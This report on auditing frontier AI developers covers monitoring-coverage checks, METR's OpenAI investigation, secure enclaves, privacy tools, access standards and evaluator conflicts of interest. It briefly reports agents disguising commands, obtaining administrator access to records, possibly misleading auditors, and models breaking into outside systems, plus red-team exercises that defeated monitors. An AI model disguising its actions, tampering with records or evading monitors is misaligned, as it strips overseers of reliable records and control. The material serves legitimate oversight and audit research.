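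Neither the sample nor a check of all 400 deployments on the list would reveal deployments missing from it. To find those, the auditor has to start from a different record, preferably one that other people keep for another purpose. Running a large model takes computing power, which companies track to allocate costs and plan capacity. The auditor gets these records directly from the infrastructure team and finds 430 entries for services that ran the company's models, 30 of which do not match the list. Staff show that 18 of the 30 are duplicates or old names, but the other 12 are real deployments with no monitoring.

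The claim of full coverage is now false, but the size of the gap depends on what the auditor counts. Twelve deployments out of 412 is about 3%, but if those 12 produced a fifth of all outputs, the gap is 20% of outputs. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said monitoring had expanded to "most other forms" of internal agent use. An auditor who sees a qualifier like "most" should ask for a list of the remaining forms.

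A gap of this kind went unnoticed at Anthropic for eleven months. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters against biological weapons were off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that would have sent the traffic for review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, so a sample drawn from the systems it covered could not have found the problem. Computing records should have shown the traffic, but someone would have had to compare them with the filter records. A later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that similar problems were more likely than it had thought.

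During its investigation at OpenAI, METR tested whether the transcripts it received were complete. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method could easily miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. After METR noted the limitation, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It also found that many transcripts were missing small pieces, so the dataset captured only a little over 90% of what agents had done there.

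The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. But even if all 100 messages had matched, up to about 3% of the activity could have been missing. Agents had also communicated through other channels, which a sample from this board would not cover. OpenAI's change of server on 6 July had erased an earlier board, so for the days before the change METR had a single transcript and OpenAI's attestation that no critical steps were missing.

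AI agents can also falsify records. METR estimated that in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another, apparently as a small experiment. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board much, but could not rule it out. For audits of AI agents, the second record should be one that the agents cannot edit.

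Interviews can uncover systems and events that appear in no file. When METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, several said that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, well before the dates the investigation covered. An auditor should choose whom to interview, including the engineers who run the systems, and should see them without their managers, because employees may be reluctant to contradict a manager in the room and the manager may answer for them. Asking several people the same open question separately, such as "Where does this model run?", shows where their accounts differ. The auditor can then check the records to find out who is right. Private interviews work better if staff are also protected against retaliation, since a manager may guess who spoke.

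### Privacy, volume and reliance on staff

Usage records contain customers' conversations, which may include medical details or business secrets. Contracts and privacy law restrict what a company can pass on. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, sharing personal data with an auditor needs a legal basis, and the company should share no more than the purpose requires. One compromise is to let software read the conversations. In a pilot with METR and a group at the University of Oxford, Anthropic had Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions the researchers had written. This method can show how common a known behaviour is, but it is less suited to finding problems nobody has thought of. Records of the company's own tests and training runs raise fewer privacy concerns, so customer privacy is a poor reason to withhold them.

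The volume of material is harder to deal with. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1 in 70 chance of including any of the seven. Auditors looking for rare events must therefore search for particular signs, and they will miss events that do not show those signs.

No team can read such files unaided. Many of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and its staff had six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, too much for METR to check in full. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents ran on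 GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled METR's staff. Using another developer's model would have reduced that risk, but would have meant giving that model access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive files.

Auditors also depend on the people they are auditing. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider can learn. METR had no direct access to the relevant data in OpenAI's systems, so it had to request datasets and ask staff how they had compiled them. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. Even with staff help, METR at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

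Staff who explain the records can steer an auditor, whether or not they mean to. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking for an inventory of the company's data systems before requesting any particular file, and then checking which systems staff have not mentioned. The auditor should also note which leads came from staff and check the important ones against a record that those staff do not control.

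## Protecting secrets while auditors work

The records that let an auditor check a company's claims would also help a thief or a competitor. Companies therefore have honest reasons to limit access, but a company that wants to hide a bad result can give the same reasons.

### The case against deep access

A company that loses control of its model weights cannot get them back or stop whoever has them from removing the safeguards. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, cites this leak as an example of accidental exposure.

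A developer's secrets can leak even if auditors take no files. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone who analyses enough of a model's output probabilities can also learn details of its size and architecture.

Every outside organisation with a login gives attackers another way in. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large volumes of customer data. A small audit firm with access to several developers' systems would be an attractive target for the same kind of attack. Its findings would also be worth stealing, because attackers could use a precise account of how a safeguard fails to work out how to get past it.

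Outside evaluators' own systems can also fail. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four break-ins by its models happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and Anthropic partly blamed operational security. No secrets leaked, but the incidents weaken any assumption that specialist evaluators run secure environments.

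Finally, protecting against these risks takes up security staff's time, and a company may not have the staff to spare. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation.

### How likely leaks are

Public evidence does not support a numerical estimate of how likely auditors are to leak secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely but give no rate. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Their examples come mostly from outside auditing. For instance, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing the company's AI secrets. The LLaMA leak is the closest case, but Meta had distributed copies of the model, and an auditor working on the company's servers would not receive one.

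A record with no leaks would not prove much yet either. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those assessments led to a leak, the 3/n rule would only exclude leak rates above about 10% per assessment, with 95% confidence.

The RUSI framework deals with this uncertainty by rating how much each kind of access would contribute to each of seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It treats harmful use of the model as a possible outcome of these risks. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. Permission to read them is a high risk for theft and accidental exposure, while access to evaluation results is a high risk only for accidental exposure.

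The ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing these dangers. Even so, the first recommendation RUSI lists for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

The case against deep access is therefore strongest for copies of the weights, where even a small risk of a leak could be too great. It is much weaker for board minutes or logs of old incidents, and the risk of weight theft is not a reason for a company to withhold those records.

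### Safeguards and what they cost the audit

| Safeguard | What enters | What leaves | What it protects | What it costs the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company premises and devices | Auditors, without their own devices | Notes and findings that the company clears | Documents, logs, customer data | The auditors' own tools; privacy from the company |
| Staff screening | Auditors' personal and financial details | A decision on each person | Everything, against spies and competitors | Delay; fewer eligible auditors |
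| Limits on notes and copying | Questions and requests for files | Little beyond the final report | Code, prompts, dangerous findings | Evidence for the conclusion |
| Separated duties | Specialists, each with a limited task | Partial findings | The full picture, if one person leaks | Connections between records |
| Controlled interface | The auditor's prompts and code | Outputs, scores, measurements | Weights | Secrecy of the tests; unsupported methods |
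| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and tests | Results that both sides agreed to release | Both sides' secrets | Quick follow-up questions |
| Privacy-preserving queries | Statistical questions | Approximate totals | Individual customers | Rare events and individual cases |

For work on site, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list review rooms, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens. Other industries use such measures routinely. However, the company can see from the logs which lead the auditor is following, and a manager with access to them could prepare staff before an interview. A security team that does not report to the managers under audit could hold the logs instead.

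If the company controls screening, it can also easily exclude a critic by citing a vague "security concern." Published grounds for refusal, or vetting by an outside body, would make that harder.

Restrictions on notes do little to protect weights. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. An auditor who carried out 10 megabytes of notes a day, far more than anyone could type, would need 38 years to copy the whole model. Restrictions also do little to protect an important training trick that fits in a sentence, because an auditor can memorise it. A ban on notes is most useful for material that is too long to memorise but short enough to fit in notes, such as source code, long lists of settings, or prompts that defeat a safeguard. A company could protect the weights with a limit on file size and let auditors write freely about most other things.

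Separating duties limits what any one person can leak, but somebody has to combine the findings. At OpenAI, a specialist who saw only the agents' transcripts and a colleague who saw only the approval to restart experiments could each miss that the approval came after a warning. One lead auditor with access to both sets of findings would solve this, but that person could leak more than either specialist.

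A controlled interface can provide the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe without releasing the weights. But the company can read the auditor's tests and might train on them, even by accident. The auditor also has to trust that the right model is answering and that the server ran the analysis as written. Secure enclaves address part of this problem.

### Secure enclaves

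A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor and a company can share one.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can recognise the chip's digital signature.
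2. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts its memory. It also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the list. Engineers call this remote attestation, which is unrelated to the attestations that a company signs.
3. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects. If the source code is public, either side can build the software itself and check that the fingerprints match.
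4. The company then sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted. Both sides review and approve the code that will run.
5. The enclave runs the code, releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask, Messing and colleagues would allow this if the hidden parts can call only approved functions that cannot send data out, such as basic mathematical operations.

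In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the signed list also shows people outside the enclave that a particular test ran, without showing them the model. The list cannot show that the company loaded the same model its customers use, so the auditor still has to compare fingerprints of the weights.

The nonprofit OpenMined tested the approach in 2024 with staff from AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither put real secrets at risk.

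In two 2026 tests, both Google DeepMind and the outside evaluators had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. The questions covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second test with its own private questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

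The secrecy was less complete than described above. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than an enclave normally requires.

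The trial also gave the evaluators only black-box access to the model, so they could not examine activations or training logs. They did not have to reveal their questions, which is valuable because a company cannot train on questions it has never seen. Flash Lite is a small model that ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need clusters, where the timing of messages between chips could leak information.

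Enclaves can have ordinary software flaws too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of a Meta system built on the same families of AMD and Nvidia hardware as the 2024 trial. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. Reports on both OpenMined trials cite an Nvidia estimate that the protection slows the chips by less than 5%. Human time matters more, and Trask, Messing and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. If every new analysis took 28 minutes to approve, an auditor could run about 17 in an eight-hour day. That is enough for a fixed benchmark but slow for an investigation in which each answer prompts another question. The auditor and the company could approve a flexible set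 of tools in advance, but the company would then have more code to review and more possible outputs to consider.

### Privacy-preserving queries

The auditor may need only totals from customer data. Under differential privacy, a system adds random noise to each answer, which makes it hard to tell whether any one conversation was in the data. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1.

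For a simple count, the standard method adds noise that stays within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. With ε at 0.1, that is 30 in either direction. If 5,000 conversations out of a million broke a rule, the auditor would usually see a figure between about 4,970 and 5,030, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If only seven did, the auditor could not distinguish the answer from zero. Repeated questions weaken the protection because the values of ε add up. Ten questions at 0.1 each give a combined ε of 1 and a factor of about 2.7.

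Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a mathematical statement, such as that a particular model produced a particular score, without revealing the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

### Conclusions that an auditor must defend later

An auditor may have to defend a finding months after the audit ends. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the auditor found 12 deployments with no monitoring, the agreement banned copies and required the auditor to destroy all notes at the end. After publication, the company says that the 12 were abandoned test entries. The auditor remembers staff confirming that they were live but cannot name the entries or produce the computing records, so readers have only the auditor's memory to weigh against the company's files.

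To prevent theft of the model, the RUSI framework recommends both that evaluators have policies for storing transcripts securely and that contracts require the destruction of data. These recommendations conflict, but an agreement could satisfy both by setting how long the auditor must keep its evidence before destroying it. That period should last at least as long as anyone can dispute the report.

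Enclaves can create the same problem, because they erase their contents when they shut down. If only a failure rate leaves the enclave, nobody can reread the answers to see whether the scoring was wrong. In the 2026 trial, AVERI received the model's answers and had its own staff judge them, which avoided this problem.

Sealed work papers let auditors preserve evidence without removing it from the company. The auditor writes notes on a company machine and stores them there with the files that support each finding. Opening the archive requires two keys, one held by each side, so the company cannot read what an employee said in a private interview and the auditor cannot remove secrets. When leaving, the auditor takes only a digital fingerprint of the archive, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. In a dispute, both sides open the archive in front of a regulator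 or an agreed reviewer, who checks the fingerprint first.

The fingerprint exposes tampering but does not prevent deletion, and a company could refuse to use its key. A neutral custodian could hold a second encrypted copy and a spare key. If that is too risky, the contract could let the auditor say publicly that the company failed to produce the archive. The shared log in the 2024 trial, which let each side verify every recorded action, could supply part of the archive. The log would show what the auditor ran but not why the auditor reached a conclusion, so the notes would still matter.

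Auditors can also have the facts confirmed before they leave. In the example, the company could sign an attestation that its computing records contained 430 entries and that 12 were live deployments without monitoring. It could still dispute how serious the gap was, but not that it existed. A second auditor could repeat the most important checks while the records are still available, so the finding does not rest on one person's memory. Both steps take time, and the first gives the company an early chance to bargain over wording. If the company allows neither notes nor any substitute for them, the auditor should report that as a scope limitation, because readers will otherwise assume the evidence still exists.

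## Published minimum standards for access

An auditor who negotiates every agreement from scratch has little to cite when a company refuses a request. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Since 2025, evaluators, researchers and developers have each tried to define how much access is enough. None of the resulting documents is binding on its own, but one interprets a term in the European Union's code of practice, which has a role in law.

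### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations.

The clause on access requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access required depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot answers people in distress may only need to query it, while one who suspects a model has a concealed ability may need to fine-tune it. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which no single kind of access worked best for everything.

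The drawback is that the two sides can disagree about what is sufficient. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code describes concretely when an evaluator needs each method. The wording also suits model tests better than company audits. For example, "system characteristic" does not obviously cover whether managers ignored a warning.

Under Section 2.2, the company whose system is under evaluation must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 is less strict about conflicts of interest, requiring the evaluator only to disclose them. Its checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor, and it calls for disclosure of any equity stake a competitor holds in the evaluator.

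Both sections use the past tense, since they describe an evaluation that has already taken place. AEF-1 lets readers see whether an evaluation met the conditions, but it gives an evaluator no right to demand anything from a company. An evaluator can warn a company in advance that a restriction will appear in the checklist, and that warning becomes more persuasive as more evaluators use the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum says early adopters include Transluce, METR and SecureBio.

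### The letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum's letter of September 2026 asks for more, because it concerns evaluators who work inside a company and examine its practices as well as its models. It sets five conditions:

1. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
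2. Each company should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and to publish findings and evidence, subject to limited redaction.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a critical report.
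5. Evaluators should see the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The fifth condition bases evaluators' access on what employees have, so nobody needs to draw up a list of files. It also makes it hard for a company to use the common excuse that a record is too sensitive for a vetted evaluator on its premises if a dozen of its own risk staff open that record every week.

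But evaluators with the same access as staff may miss the same problems. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, and an outsider with the risk team's access might not have noticed sooner. A company could also meet the letter's condition by giving its own risk team less access. The letter doesn't set a minimum period or computing budget either.

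### Assurance levels and access levels

Two papers from January 2026 propose levels with confusingly similar names. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while the access levels of Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (AL1 to AL3) describe what access an evaluator receives. An auditor could have the deepest access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company that built it.

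At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company.

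AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The auditor takes less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Comparing a company's list of deployments with its computing records can expose a careless omission, but someone determined to deceive could edit both, so AAL-4 would require evidence that the company could not have altered.

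The paper recommends following an audit at any level with automated monitoring of what changes fastest, periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and further reviews after a major release or serious incident. Each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues started from a gap in the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and they match a level of access to each phrase.

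| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

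The match is the paper's own interpretation of the code, and the paper describes the standards as likely to change over time. The middle row is already in dispute because Apollo Research (2026) argues that state-of-the-art assurance requires deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with evaluation awareness. On that view, a company offering AL2 would not meet the state-of-the-art standard that AL2 is meant to represent.

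Each level also combines access to the model with information about it, which an auditor may need separately. The paper itself treats access, information and time as distinct. Someone investigating whether training rewarded deception, for example, may need comprehensive training records but only ordinary queries, and no level matches that combination. The agreement for such an audit should specify each item instead of citing a level.

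### The developers' position

By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, calls for "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" third-party assessment "where appropriate". Under its report, developers may bring in assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce a meaningful result, given the model, how people will use it, the assessor's qualifications and the risk.

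Outsiders can add to a developer's own assessments of capabilities and safeguards by increasing confidence in a safety claim, applying independent methods or supplying expertise that the company lacks. These tasks require different access. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment, the outsider needs the company's test records to examine how it ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions. A robustness assessment applies independent methods and may depend more on access to the model itself. A uniform minimum could expose secrets in one case and omit essential access in the other.

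This argument is sound but incomplete, and AEF-1 also ties access to the question. The developer still decides what the purpose is, when outside assessment is appropriate and whom to ask. A company worried about the answer could choose a narrow purpose and provide all the access that purpose requires. An independent auditor would need at least the right to say publicly that the purpose was too narrow.

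### What each standard covers

The table leaves out the Frontier Model Forum's position, which is a way of choosing access and sets no minimum.

| | AEF-1 | Letter on embedded evaluators | AI Assurance Levels | Access levels AL1–AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Enough to assess the characteristic in question | Same as senior risk staff | Internals, in proportion to the audit's scope and level | Black-box to white-box |
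| Data | Depends on the evaluation | Same as senior risk staff, except sensitive customer and third-party data | Training processes, in proportion | Minimal to comprehensive information about training data |
| Records | Depends on the evaluation | Same as senior risk staff | Computing allocation and governance records, in proportion | Deployment settings, internal test results and safeguards, in increasing detail |
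| Staff | Depends on the evaluation | Candid one-on-one conversations | Interviews, in proportion | Not a separate category |
| Time | Depends on the evaluation | No period stated | Repeated reviews and continuous monitoring | A separate scale, from no access before release to over 20 business days |
| Right to publish | Conflicts of interest disclosed | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction | Summarised or redacted public report; full report for the board | Outside its subject |

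Agreement between the columns is weaker support than it seems, because the same people helped to write several of the documents. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, is the lead author of AEF-1, a co-author of the paper on assurance levels and a signatory of the letter. The shared terminology is still incomplete, and the first part of the plan in RUSI (2026) is to harmonise language and access tiers.

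The differences matter more in a case like the earlier example, where a company claimed that it monitored every internal deployment of its models and gave the auditor a list of 400 deployments. With access to the company's computing records, the auditor would have found 12 more that had no monitoring.

Under AEF-1, the evaluator could argue that only the computing records are sufficient, since inspecting the list cannot show that it is complete. The company could answer that coverage concerns its operations, not a system. If the company refused to hand over the records, the evaluator could report that the access was insufficient but could not compel the company to provide them.

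The letter would probably lead the evaluator to the missing deployments. If the company's senior risk staff can open the computing records, so can the evaluator. But if the staff work from the same list of 400, equal access adds nothing, and the evaluator has to hope that an engineer mentions the other systems in a private conversation.

At AAL-1, an auditor could accept the list, check the deployments on it and state that the conclusion assumes the list is complete. An audit at AAL-2 should go further, because it relies less on what the company says and because Brundage and colleagues include computing allocation in the information auditors should receive. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had deleted entries from the computing records.

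An agreement could grant AL3, the highest access level, and still leave the 12 deployments undiscovered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues designed their levels for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so the evaluator receives the model's weights and comprehensive information about it. Neither includes a list of every place where the company runs its models.

A confirmatory assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, would examine how the company reached its conclusion about coverage. A good assessor would ask how staff compiled the list. The depth the company had chosen would determine whether the assessor could then compare the list with the computing records.

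### Conflicts of interest and the next invitation

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that critics doubt both the independence of evaluators and the science they rely on. The most detailed objections about independence concern the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of its members grew with funding from the effective altruism movement and share staff and board members with one another and with the AI industry. For instance, the chief executive of one member used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

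People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then found several gaps in its conflict-of-interest rules. The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the company or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who resigned last month, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

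In one example from the post, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. In another, a researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not show the earlier job.

Section 2.4 partly answers this criticism, since its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to include a job offer. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure section, so readers could find out about them. But the second example shows the risk of leaving such disclosures to judgement. Evaluators might also object that few people have the skills for this work and that some of them learned those skills at AI companies. That would be a reason not to ban former employees, but it is a poor reason to leave their employment history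 out of a checklist, because disclosure does not exclude anyone.

Bak-Coleman also notes that section 2.2 forbids control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the case illustrates a gap in the rule but is not evidence of bias. For medical guidelines, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could similarly exclude anyone with a tie to a competitor from the final judgement.

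The prospect of future access can also influence evaluators, and this is harder to regulate. A flat fee of $1 million, paid whatever the evaluator finds, would satisfy the letter's rule on payment. But if a critical report reduces the chance of an identical contract next year from 90% to 50%, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $400,000. An evaluator that takes no fee faces the same pressure if it needs the company's models and records for its next study.

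METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise and some of its judgements. Companies could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether any did. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called an improvement on earlier arrangements. Readers can allow for this pressure because METR disclosed it, but they cannot tell how much it changed the findings.

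The letter's fourth condition is the most direct response because it calls for protection from retaliation and for secure funding. It would help against a lawsuit or a cancelled contract, but less against a company that does not renew a contract, because the company can always say it wanted different expertise. Having several evaluators inside each company makes any one of them less able to hide a problem, but all of them may want to be invited back.

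A stronger remedy is to give companies less say in who audits them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry in either direction. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would then have a reason to fear being too lenient, which AEF-1's disclosure rules alone do not give them.

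### Access without sound methods

Other critics think the debate about access distracts from a more basic problem, which Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. If nobody knows which observation would show that a model is safe, auditors won't know either, even with the same access as employees.

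In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as biologists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one example, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, based on finding less of it in treated cells. But the cells could also be breaking the protein down faster.

The monitoring example has the same weakness. If the 12 unmonitored deployments produce a fifth of all outputs, monitors receive the other 80%, but they can miss problems in the outputs they receive. At the METR detection rates given earlier, 80% with the model's reasoning and 52% without it, the company would catch about 64% or 42% of bad behaviour, assuming it is spread evenly across outputs. The computing records establish only the share of outputs that monitors receive. Measuring detection requires planting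 known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitors flag it.

METR has responded to the lack of methods by publishing some. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents, and on assessing whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment and whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. Almost all of this requires access to internal records or systems, so access and method depend on each other, as they do in the study of training runs. Publishing the methods also lets critics find faults in them before a company relies on the result.

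Developers accept part of the argument too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations can go wrong, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Published methods are not yet settled. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR describes the evaluators' access as high. Even so, it reports that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. More access would not necessarily have resolved that uncertainty. Agreeing in advance on what to measure and which results would count against the company might have helped, and a minimum standard could require evaluators to publish both before they begin.

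## What AI companies have granted evaluators in 2026

No published standard forces AI companies to give evaluators access, so evaluators still work under whatever terms they can negotiate. Over about a year, the access they get has expanded from reading a company's report to working in its offices, and METR has done both.

### METR's reviews and monitor tests

In a pilot report from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

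In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the version of 11 February and one that METR received on 3 March. An appendix explains how the two reviews differ. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists private evidence that includes five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

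Since the company wrote both the reports and the answers, these reviews could test its arguments better than its facts.

In an exercise published in March, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by spending three weeks inside the company playing an AI agent trying to get past them. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. With that access, they would have caught the attack almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

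METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on it and found several new vulnerabilities. A document review would probably have missed them, since a company's documents describe how its monitors are meant to work.

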